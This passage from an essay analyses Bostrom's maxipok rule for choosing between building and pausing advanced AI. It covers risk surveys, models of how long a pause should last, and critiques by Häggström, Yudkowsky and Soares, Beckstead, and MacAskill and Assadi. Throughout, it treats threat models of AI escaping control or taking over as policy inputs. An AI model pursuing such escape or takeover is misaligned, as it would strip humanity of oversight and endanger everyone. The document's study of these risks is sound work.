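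In this sense, people can judge a probability without records. Bostrom accepts that most of the existential risk in the next century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities, but he denies that this makes the risks negligible. *Risk and uncertainty*, a forum post, goes further and questions whether having probabilities really differs from lacking them.

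Interpreting maxipok's probabilities as epistemic removes one objection to the rule, which is that nobody has observed how often civilizations survive building AI. The rule may still not give an answer, because even an ideally reasonable observer might have imprecise beliefs when the evidence is thin, and real people cannot easily check what such an observer would think. Two people with different evidence could also apply maxipok correctly and make different choices.

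Estimates can be useful even if they are accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100, as Hellman argues in a chapter on the risk of nuclear war. If deterrence had a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, about the same as the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike, the risk would be acceptable. If the chance were 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war.

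Hellman asks whether a single risk is tolerable. Comparing two options may require more or less accuracy than that, depending on whether the errors in their estimates are independent. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the chooser can be sure which option is riskier only when one estimate is more than a hundred times the other. But if both estimates depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as how quickly AI will improve, an error in that assumption may raise or lower both by a similar factor and leave their order unchanged, so the comparison can be clear even when the ranges overlap.

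### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A risk estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Bostrom, citing a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that this possibility often matters more than the estimate itself when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely small probability.

Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then:

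(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

This is about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Checking the calculation for mistakes could therefore change the total a great deal, whereas making it more precise, so that it gave one in ten billion, would hardly change the total.

Model error can therefore erase most of the difference between two options. Suppose a second option has a risk of one in ten million according to its own analysis, a hundred times the first option's stated risk. If that analysis is as likely to be flawed as the first, and the risk would again be 1 in 100 if it were, the second option's overall risk is about 1.01 in 100,000, only 1% higher than the first's. If the first analysis were twice as likely to be flawed, the first option's risk would double to about 2 in 100,000,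 and maxipok would favor the second. At this scale, the choice depends mostly on how likely each analysis is to be flawed and how high the risk would be if it were. An option that many critics have examined may be safer than a newer one with a lower estimated risk.

The effect is much weaker when the estimated risks are large. In the example of building and pausing, the risk is 0.20 for building and 0.05 for pausing, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of error barely changes either. Suppose the estimate for building is reliable but the analysis of pausing might be flawed, and the risk of pausing is 0.50 if it is. Pausing would then be the riskier option only if the chance of a flaw exceeded one in three. That much doubt may be reasonable for a policy that nobody has tried, but someone who appeals to model error at this scale has to argue for large doubts about one option in particular, because general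 doubts about all such estimates do not favor either option.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

Any action has consequences that no one can foresee, and some might matter more than the intended ones. Philosophers call this the problem of cluelessness. Stewart traces it to James Lenman's work in 2000 and cites Andreas Mogensen's example of a child drowning in the Danube. Saving the child seems obviously right, but the child might grow up to commit mass atrocities. The problem is serious for maxipok because the rule concerns the whole future. If we cannot tell whether saving a child makes the world better or worse, it may seem absurd to claim to know whether pausing AI makes existential catastrophe more or less likely over the next million years.

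Some unforeseeable effects don't change which option is less likely to end in catastrophe. Either choice will affect who meets whom, who is born and who goes into politics, and any of this might cause or prevent a catastrophe centuries later. But if the chooser has no more reason to expect such effects from one option than from the other, they change both risks by about the same amount.

Cases are harder when there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safer, or it might move development to less careful countries. It might strengthen international cooperation or create a tool for tyranny. Because there are specific reasons to expect each effect, we can't assume they cancel out as accidental effects might. A reasonable person might hold some probability assignments on which pausing is safer and others on which building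 is. Cluelessness is then an especially bad case of disagreement between assignments, and maxipok doesn't determine which option to choose.

Whether that happens depends on how large the foreseeable difference is. Suppose the risks of 0.20 for building and 0.05 for pausing cover only the next century, and that humanity faces a further 10% risk later if it builds now and survives. Building then gives a total chance of an acceptable outcome of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Pausing gives a better chance unless the later risk after a pause is above about 24%, more than twice the later risk after building, since 0.95 × 0.76 is also about 0.72. The chooser need only judge whether pausing would make the later risk that much greater, without foreseeing the next million years in detail.

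That is still a hard judgment, and someone who thinks that advanced AI would protect humanity from most later threats might well say yes. But evidence and argument can help with it, because it concerns a few large effects. Everyday choices are harder to assess. When Bostrom's administrator sets up a mailing list, the foreseeable effect on existential risk is so small that almost any unforeseen side effect could outweigh it. Cluelessness is therefore a more serious problem for maxipok as a guide to ordinary good works than for its use in decisions that directly change the risk by several percentage points.

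## Applying the rule to building or pausing advanced AI

A follower of maxipok chooses between building and pausing by comparing the total probability of existential catastrophe if companies keep developing AI on the current course with the total probability if they pause. The first total covers every way that building could end in catastrophe, including an AI that escapes control, a group that uses AI to seize power permanently, and a gradual loss of human influence over the future.

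The second number is easy to underestimate, because most proposals for a pause end with someone building the AI after all. Humanity first has to survive the wait, with its ordinary dangers, misuse of the AI that already exists, and abuse of any powers that governments acquire to enforce the pause. The pause then has to end, since an endless one may itself be a catastrophe. Finally, the launch has to go well. If w, q and p are the chances of failing at each of these steps after passing the earlier ones, the total risk from pausing is:

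1 − (1 − w) × (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With invented values of 3% for w, 5% for q and 5% for p, the total risk from pausing is about 12%. If building now carries a risk of 20%, maxipok favors the pause. But if nobody uses the pause to make AI safer, p stays at 20% and the total rises to about 26%, because the pause adds risk without making the launch less dangerous.

### Estimates for the current course

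*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part. In one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

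Later studies put the question to very different respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version to survey the audience of an event at Harvard, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. This result is hard to compare with the earlier one because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and the new wording asked about "unimpeded" AI development. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median was 10%, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, since they were probably trained on much of the same text.

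Other recent studies asked about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and humanity could recover from either, so the figure is not an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe.

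*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked experts how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The survey's death threshold also fits existential catastrophe poorly, because humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people, and an AI could take permanent control without killing anyone.

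Well-known individuals differ even more than the survey medians. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites estimates of the chance that losing control of AI leads to human extinction. They range from 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the danger. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. In March 2026, the mean forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

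Even a sincere and well-informed estimate of AI risk may be the wrong one to use in maxipok, because most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe include the chance that humanity will do something to prevent it. The campaign group PauseAI keeps a list of such estimates. Its founder puts the risk at 40% and says that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so the risk without a pause must be higher than 40%. If 50 of those 60 points depend on a successful pause, catastrophe accounts for 40 of the other 50, and the risk without a pause is 80%. Someone who compared his 40% with an estimate of the risk with a pause would count part of the benefit of a pause as a benefit of building.

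### Estimates that assume a slowdown

None of these surveys includes an estimate of the total risk if humanity pauses AI development. The 2026 survey compares slow with rapid progress, but progress might be slow because the technology is difficult, so the figures don't show what would happen if governments deliberately slowed AI development. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a world with "pragmatic mitigations", which are not a pause either. The experts still gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities in that world.

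A few researchers have estimated the risk under a deliberate slowdown. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares plans that require different amounts of political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under this plan and 75% under Plan E, in which there is almost no dedicated effort.

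*AI 2040*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also calls its proposal Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central recommendation as a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. Development continues under supervision, so the plan resembles a pause mainly in that it delays superintelligence.

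*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world adopts the plan. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but adds that every alternative is worse. Under maxipok, an option with a 15% risk of catastrophe is the right choice if every other option is riskier.

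These estimates assume that the slowdown happens as planned. A government can't guarantee that, and the group puts the chance that anything like its plan will happen at 5–20%. If an attempt at Greenblatt's Plan A had an even chance of succeeding and otherwise collapsed into Plan E, the risk of a takeover would be 41%, not 7%. His figures cover only AI takeover, so a follower of maxipok would have to add the risk of other catastrophes during the ten years and the risk that the slowdown never ends.

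### How far to trust the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and earlier impacts. People estimating extinction risk from AI have no comparable record or accepted theory to calculate from, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

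Past forecasts give some support to this view. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting events) made predictions about threats to humanity. Saeri and colleagues note that the participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked the tournament's forecasts, when 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the check gave little reason to trust either the pessimists or the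 optimists about extinction.

A survey's wording may also matter. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the researcher survey for framing its question in a way that promoted the idea of extinction. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used open-ended questions and found that most worries were about nearer, more social problems than extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the original survey, replies that every respondent answered questions about such outcomes in two different ways. Three of the four versions of the question had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can worry most about discrimination and still give extinction a 5% chance.

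Causation is a harder problem for maxipok. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's post, points out that policy requires an estimate of what an intervention would change. In his example, an asteroid is on course for Earth and everyone expects humanity to deflect it. The overall probability of extinction is low, but someone still needs to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, a single probability of AI catastrophe, even an accurate one, doesn't show how much building or pausing advanced AI would change the risk.

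Someone who rejects all these estimates still has to choose. If they favor building because the danger is speculative, they are still judging that pausing is no safer. The estimates are too weak to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but running a model with a range of them may show whether that difference would change the choice.

### How long to wait

A simple model treats a pause as a race between two processes. Safety research makes an eventual launch less dangerous, while other threats give humanity a small chance of catastrophe each year. Let h be this background risk per year, p₀ the risk of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. After t years, the launch risk is p₀ × e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch is:

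S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−rt))

If p is the current launch risk, waiting slightly longer reduces it at a rate of r × p a year. The cost is that humanity may not survive to launch at all, which lowers the chance of success at a rate of h × (1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

p = h / (r + h)

If the launch risk is already below that level, any delay makes catastrophe more likely. Otherwise, the best wait is (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (r + h) / h) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

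The result agrees with a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes in a footnote to his paper on superintelligence. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. "Safety improvement" has to mean growth in 1 − p, the chance of a successful launch. The proportional rate of that growth is r × p / (1 − p), and setting it equal to h gives the formula above.

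The table shows the best wait if launching today carries a 20% risk.

| Background risk (h) | Rate of safety progress (r) | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2% a year | 72 years | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 0.1% a year | 10% a year | 30 years | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% a year | 50% a year | 9 years | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1% a year | 2% a year | None | 20% | 20% |
| 1% a year | 10% a year | 8 years | 9.1% | 16% |
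| 1% a year | 50% a year | 5 years | 2.0% | 6.4% |

When safety progress is 10% a year, increasing the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year shortens the best wait from 30 years to 8 and quadruples the total risk. Humanity should launch immediately if the background risk is above 2.5% a year. Faster safety progress doesn't always mean a longer wait, because researchers may finish the useful work sooner.

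The forecasts above suggest that the background risk is low. In the Metaculus forecasts, sources other than AI account for about two percentage points of extinction risk by 2100, or roughly 0.03% a year. In the 2026 survey's rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI. The five-point difference is about 0.07% a year, and most such disasters would not be existential. If these figures are even roughly right and safety research makes steady progress, maxipok favors a pause of decades over an immediate launch.

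### What the model leaves out

That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the pause, including that it always ends on the chosen date. Suppose a pause might never end, and that this counts as a catastrophe. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, a 30-year pause is still safer than launching today unless the chance of it never ending exceeds about 17%. With a background risk of 1%, a chance of about 5% is enough to make the 8-year pause worse than launching today.

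The danger that the pause becomes permanent might also grow with each year of waiting, as institutions and habits form around it. A yearly chance of the pause becoming permanent has the same effect as background risk. If that chance were 0.9%, it would raise a background risk of 0.1% to an effective 1%, and the best wait would fall from 30 years to 8.

The model also assumes that a successful launch ends all background risk. This is a strong version of the Time of Perils Hypothesis, the view that existential risk will soon fall for good. If superintelligence gave no protection against other threats, humanity would face the same background risk whether it launched or waited, so Maxipok would favor waiting as long as safety research was making any progress. If superintelligence halved a background risk of 1% rather than eliminating it, the best wait would be about 14 years instead of 8.

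Safety progress may not be steady, either. Researchers might learn little during a pause if they cannot study the systems that will eventually be dangerous. Computer hardware could keep improving, letting developers advance very quickly once the pause ends, so the launch risk might rise while everyone waits. The model also has a single decision-maker who controls the launch date, but a real government can control only some developers, and secret projects might launch earlier.

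It also gives no weight to deaths during the pause. This is correct under maxipok, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today will reach a very different answer.

### Timing for people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, considering the interests of people alive now, and leaves an impersonal analysis for later. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play that game are safe.

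His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence found ways to prevent ageing, everyone might face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when:

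(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth more than a certain 40. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be about 33%.

The 97% is a risk of death, while maxipok minimizes the risk of existential catastrophe. An AI that took permanent control but kept people alive and healthy for 1,400 years would be a success in this model, even if humanity had lost most of its potential. Someone who follows maxipok would count it as an existential catastrophe.

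Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. With the same starting values as before, a launch risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, his formula gives a best wait of about three and a half months, by which time the launch risk has only fallen to about 19.4%. Maxipok gives 30 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year. The two calculations have nearly the same form, but in Bostrom's the main harm from waiting is that individuals die, at a rate of 2.5% a year, 25 times the assumed risk to humanity as a whole.

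Suppose a person values humanity's long-term survival as much as about 2,600 extra years of their own life, a little less than twice the 1,400 years they hope to gain. Under the same assumptions, they should wait ten years. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend on giving future generations little or no weight.

Other adjustments matter less. Giving less weight to future years of life than to present ones usually lengthens the wait, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it. Giving extra weight to the worst off also tends to shorten it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that a medical breakthrough would slow ageing by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense.

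### When to pause and how a pause can go wrong

In a more detailed model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Until developers can build AI as capable as humans, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once researchers can test the real system, and perhaps use it to help with their work, he expects safety research to advance rapidly for weeks or months, then somewhat more slowly for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to reach this second phase quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

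Followers of maxipok can agree that if researchers learn most once they have the real system, a year's delay at that stage achieves more than a year's delay now. But they should wait longer than would be best under Bostrom's basic model of life expectancy. Suppose safety progress has slowed to 1% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year. Under maxipok, humanity should keep waiting until the launch risk falls below about 9%, whereas under Bostrom's model people should launch as soon as it is below about 69%.

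He also recommends choosing a launch policy instead of a fixed launch date. In one version of the model, a system that is still dangerous tends to fail safety tests, so the launch comes early if the tests go well and late if they don't. Someone following maxipok has the same reason to use tests, provided that whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the results.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Development might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. Either shift could make the eventual launch more dangerous. Regulation might also slow safety researchers with paperwork. A pause that came too early might discredit the idea, so that nobody would accept one later, when it would help most. The apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism.

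These dangers, like the risk that a pause becomes permanent, depend on who imposes the pause. A company that pauses alone creates no new enforcement powers, but its lead may give it only a few months for safety research. A global prohibition would allow much more time. As a middle option, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centers are idle. Such a limited agreement may be safer than either an immediate launch or a dangerous global ban, and so the better choice under maxipok.

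### Häggström's objections

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay on what he regards as a dangerous enthusiasm for faster AI development. He notes that Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who might live in the future, and finds their absence from this analysis striking. Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom tell critics he was only working out what one moral view implies, while other readers take his recommendations as advice.

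Häggström also objects that the paper measures how long and how well people live, not what they want. Many people care about future generations, so even a policy based only on the preferences of existing people should give the future some weight. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but if he is right, maximizing life expectancy may not match what people would choose for themselves.

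Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The objection also applies to maxipok, because someone following the rule would launch if they thought launching was slightly safer, even if most people were opposed. If they thought pausing was slightly safer, they would impose a pause on people who might die waiting.

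Bostrom anticipates part of this criticism in the paper. He notes that older people may prefer a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may prefer an earlier launch for the sake of their parents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. This does not answer Häggström's point about people not yet born. Bostrom also warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to similar objections online, he has said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that it is useful to work out each part's implications separately.

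That is a reasonable defense of the method. Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is still partly justified, because the surgery comparison and the slogan about harbors are easier to remember than the restriction to existing people. The 97% threshold gives no reason to build advanced AI to someone whose concern is existential catastrophe.

### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reach the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can ensure that a superintelligence has the goals its makers intended. An AI with other goals might destroy humans because they are made of atoms it can use for something else, as Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier paper. They conclude that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the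 computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms.

As Bostrom notes, their proposed treaty has no end date, but they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest that researchers genetically enhanced to be extraordinarily intelligent might help do this safely. Their plan is therefore closer to a very long pause than a permanent one, though such a treaty could easily become permanent.

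Like Yudkowsky and Soares, a researcher who has written on gradual disempowerment wants a ban. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), the researcher says that human extinction "could be more likely than not" and calls for an international ban, arguing that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Under maxipok, the reason for a ban is slightly different. The total risk must be lower under the ban than under every other available policy, whether or not that risk is acceptable.

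The timing model shows how much this depends on the launch risk. The table below uses a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year. A pause of the best length is safer than launching today only if its chance of becoming permanent is no higher than the figure in the last column.

| Risk of launching today | Best wait | Total risk if the pause ends on time | Highest tolerable chance that it never ends |
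|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 30 years | 3.9% | 17% |
| 50% | 39 years | 4.8% | 47% |
| 95% | 46 years | 5.4% | 95% |

On these assumptions, people who disagree greatly about the launch risk should still all prefer some delay. They should differ much more over how dangerous a pause to accept. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate should support a ban even if it is more likely than not to last forever. Someone who accepts the survey median of 5% should reject any pause with more than a 2.5% chance of lasting forever.

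Slow safety progress weakens the case for a short pause, but not the case for a ban if the launch risk is very high. If the risk of launching today is 95% and safety progress is 1% a year, waiting about 235 years minimizes the total risk, at 28%. With the same rate of progress but a launch risk of 5%, launching immediately is safest. To reject a ban under maxipok, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore dispute their estimate of the launch risk or show that the ban itself would very probably end in catastrophe, not just that it might last too long.

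## The objection that the rule ignores how good the surviving futures are

Maxipok does not distinguish between OK futures, so someone following it would have to choose a pause that made humanity safer even if it also made the future much poorer.

In the example of building AI or pausing, both options led to a future worth 90 in state 3, where neither danger is real. Suppose instead that in state 3 governments set up powerful agencies to enforce the pause, the agencies survive after it ends, and humanity settles into a safe but stifling civilization worth 50. Maxipok still favors pausing, which has a 0.95 chance of an acceptable outcome, against 0.80 for building. But the expected value of pausing falls from 73.5 to (0.20 × 30) + (0.75 × 50) = 43.5, while that of building stays at 69.5.

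Much milder harm would also give building the higher expected value. The future after a pause in state 3 would have to be worth less than about 84.7, which is 6% below 90.

### How much quality outweighs the extra safety

If every catastrophe is worth 0, an option's expected value is its P(OK) multiplied by its survival value. Maxipok therefore picks the option with the lower expected value when the riskier option's survival value exceeds the safer option's by a larger factor than the safer option's P(OK) exceeds the riskier option's. With R for the riskier option and S for the safer one, the condition is:

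survival value of R ÷ survival value of S > P(OK) of S ÷ P(OK) of R

If catastrophes have a value other than zero, the chooser first subtracts it from both survival values. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. The left-hand side was originally 86.9 ÷ 77.4, or about 1.12, so maxipok and expected value agreed. After the change, the left-hand side is 86.9 ÷ 45.8, or about 1.90, so the two rules disagree.

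The table shows how far the safer option's survival value can fall below the riskier option's before the two have the same expected value.

| P(OK) of the riskier option | P(OK) of the safer option | Loss of quality that cancels the extra safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 95% |

A small difference in quality can matter more than the difference in risk when both options are fairly safe, but hardly any difference in quality can outweigh the risk when one option is extremely dangerous. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that building superintelligence would almost certainly end in catastrophe can mostly ignore the objection, because a pause would have to destroy about 95% of the future's value to be the worse choice. A loss that large would probably count as an existential catastrophe anyway.

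Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the surveyed researchers' median, cannot ignore this objection. In the timing model, with a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the best pause lowers a 5% risk to 2.6%. If the pause also made the future permanently 2.5% worse, it would do no good overall.

### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi make the same objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* with a case they call Strong World Government. In this case, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite under a strong central government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable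 at all future times.

Their division of an action's impact into existential and trajectory impact shows what maxipok misses here. With P for P(OK), K for survival value, x for the action and b for the baseline, the overall impact is:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Suppose civilization without the world government would be worth 100 if it survived, and ignore all other risks. The two parts are then:

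- Existential impact: (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5

Expected value falls from 99 to 95, so the overall impact is −4. Maxipok still favors the world government, since only the +1 counts under the rule. Forming it would be worthwhile only if it made the future less than 1% worse.

The same formula applies to the AI example, with building as the baseline. When the pause leads to 50 in state 3, pausing has an existential impact of about +13 and a trajectory impact of about −39. In the original version, the figures are +13 and −9.

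The −9 arises because pausing saves a future worth 30 and loses one worth 40, which lowers its survival value. Pausing doesn't make any surviving future worse, since humanity avoids catastrophe under both options only in state 3, which in the original version is worth 90 either way. Rescuing humanity in a damaged condition can lower the average quality of the futures in which it survives, but that is no reason to regret the rescue. The world government, by contrast, makes every surviving future worse.

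### Beckstead and Bostrom in 2013

The objection predates MacAskill and Assadi's paper by more than twelve years. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted that what matters most about our actions is their effect on humanity's long-term future, but denied that this gives existential risk any special priority.

Beckstead uses "trajectory" to mean the broad course of the world's development, including its wealth, technology, culture and happiness. Some events bring forward what would have happened anyway. For example, if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. Other events change the trajectory, as the writing of the US Constitution did, since it could easily have been different and is now hard to alter. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, but smaller ones could also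 last and affect the far future.

The enormous number of possible future lives doesn't help us choose between large and small trajectory changes. If the future is a million times bigger than we thought, preventing its loss and making it slightly better are both a million times more important. *Astronomical Waste* compares existential risk with delay, not with permanent changes in quality. A later forum post, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, argues that the importance of shaping the long-term future grows roughly in proportion to the number of people expected to live in it.

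Beckstead grants that preventing extinction would be better than making the future one millionth better. But a bigger problem is not always the better one to work on, because it may be harder to make progress on or many people may already be working on it. Suppose a budget could either lower existential risk by one part in ten million or make the future one part in a million better. The improvement would then be worth about ten times as much as the reduction in risk.

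Beckstead therefore proposed a broader principle, that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions change the world's trajectory. He thought this somewhat supported indirect strategies, such as improving education, science and political systems. Existential risks are specific enough to plan against, but nobody can predict most small trajectory changes, so it may be better to make people generally wiser than to aim at any one change. He did not think this settled the matter, since it is also very hard to estimate the long-run effects of ordinary good works.

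In a reply that Beckstead published with the post, Bostrom warned that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, but eventually reduces it to something like "do what is best", which is true but useless. He added that existential catastrophe already includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state, so maxipok covers many trajectory changes. Maxipok is also neutral between direct and indirect ways of lowering the risk, so someone who follows it could still choose to improve education.

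The disagreement depends on a claim he made in the same reply, that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. If they vary continuously, he said, people would need "a more complicated calculation". He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time.

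Bostrom conceded that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary more or less continuously, and that their effects on the long-term outcome might too. He suggested aiming for a civilization that can be trusted to resolve moral uncertainty well, or to find widely acceptable compromises where it cannot. Beckstead agreed that the key issue is whether surviving civilizations would naturally come close to the best outcome. He thought that unless we can be highly confident that they would, we cannot conclude from the size of the future alone that reducing existential risk comes first.

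### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's condition into a more exact claim, which they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, intelligent life originating with humans will almost certainly add either close to zero value to the universe or a very large amount, and no action can move the value added outside these two clusters.

Maxipok then follows if people can change the probability of the low cluster by a meaningful amount and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi do not challenge either of these further assumptions.

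The less anyone can change the risk of existential catastrophe, the less surviving futures can differ in value if maxipok is to be a good guide. If every surviving future is worth between 99 and 100, their values differ by a factor of at most about 1.01. A world government that lowered the risk of extinction from 2% to 0% would then be worth forming whatever else it did. But a project that lowered the risk by one part in a million would add only 0.0001, less than a project that raised the value of surviving futures from 99.5 to 99.6. Most projects have tiny effects on existential risk, so Dichotomy supports using maxipok to choose among them only if the upper cluster is extremely narrow.

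MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

**Surviving civilizations converge on a very good society.** This is Bostrom's idea that civilizations approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi compare it to gravity, where an object either escapes a planet's pull or ends up in orbit or on the ground. Similarly, any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. This could happen because future people work out what is morally right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society toward the same form.

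Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. With no competitors, the dictator faces no evolutionary pressure, so the resulting society depends on what the dictator wants and could be wonderful, terrible or anything in between. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If learning it would automatically make people pursue it, a dictator who liked their present goals could decide never to learn it. Even without a dictator, people might get morality wrong, put their own interests first or find that earlier decisions have limited their options.

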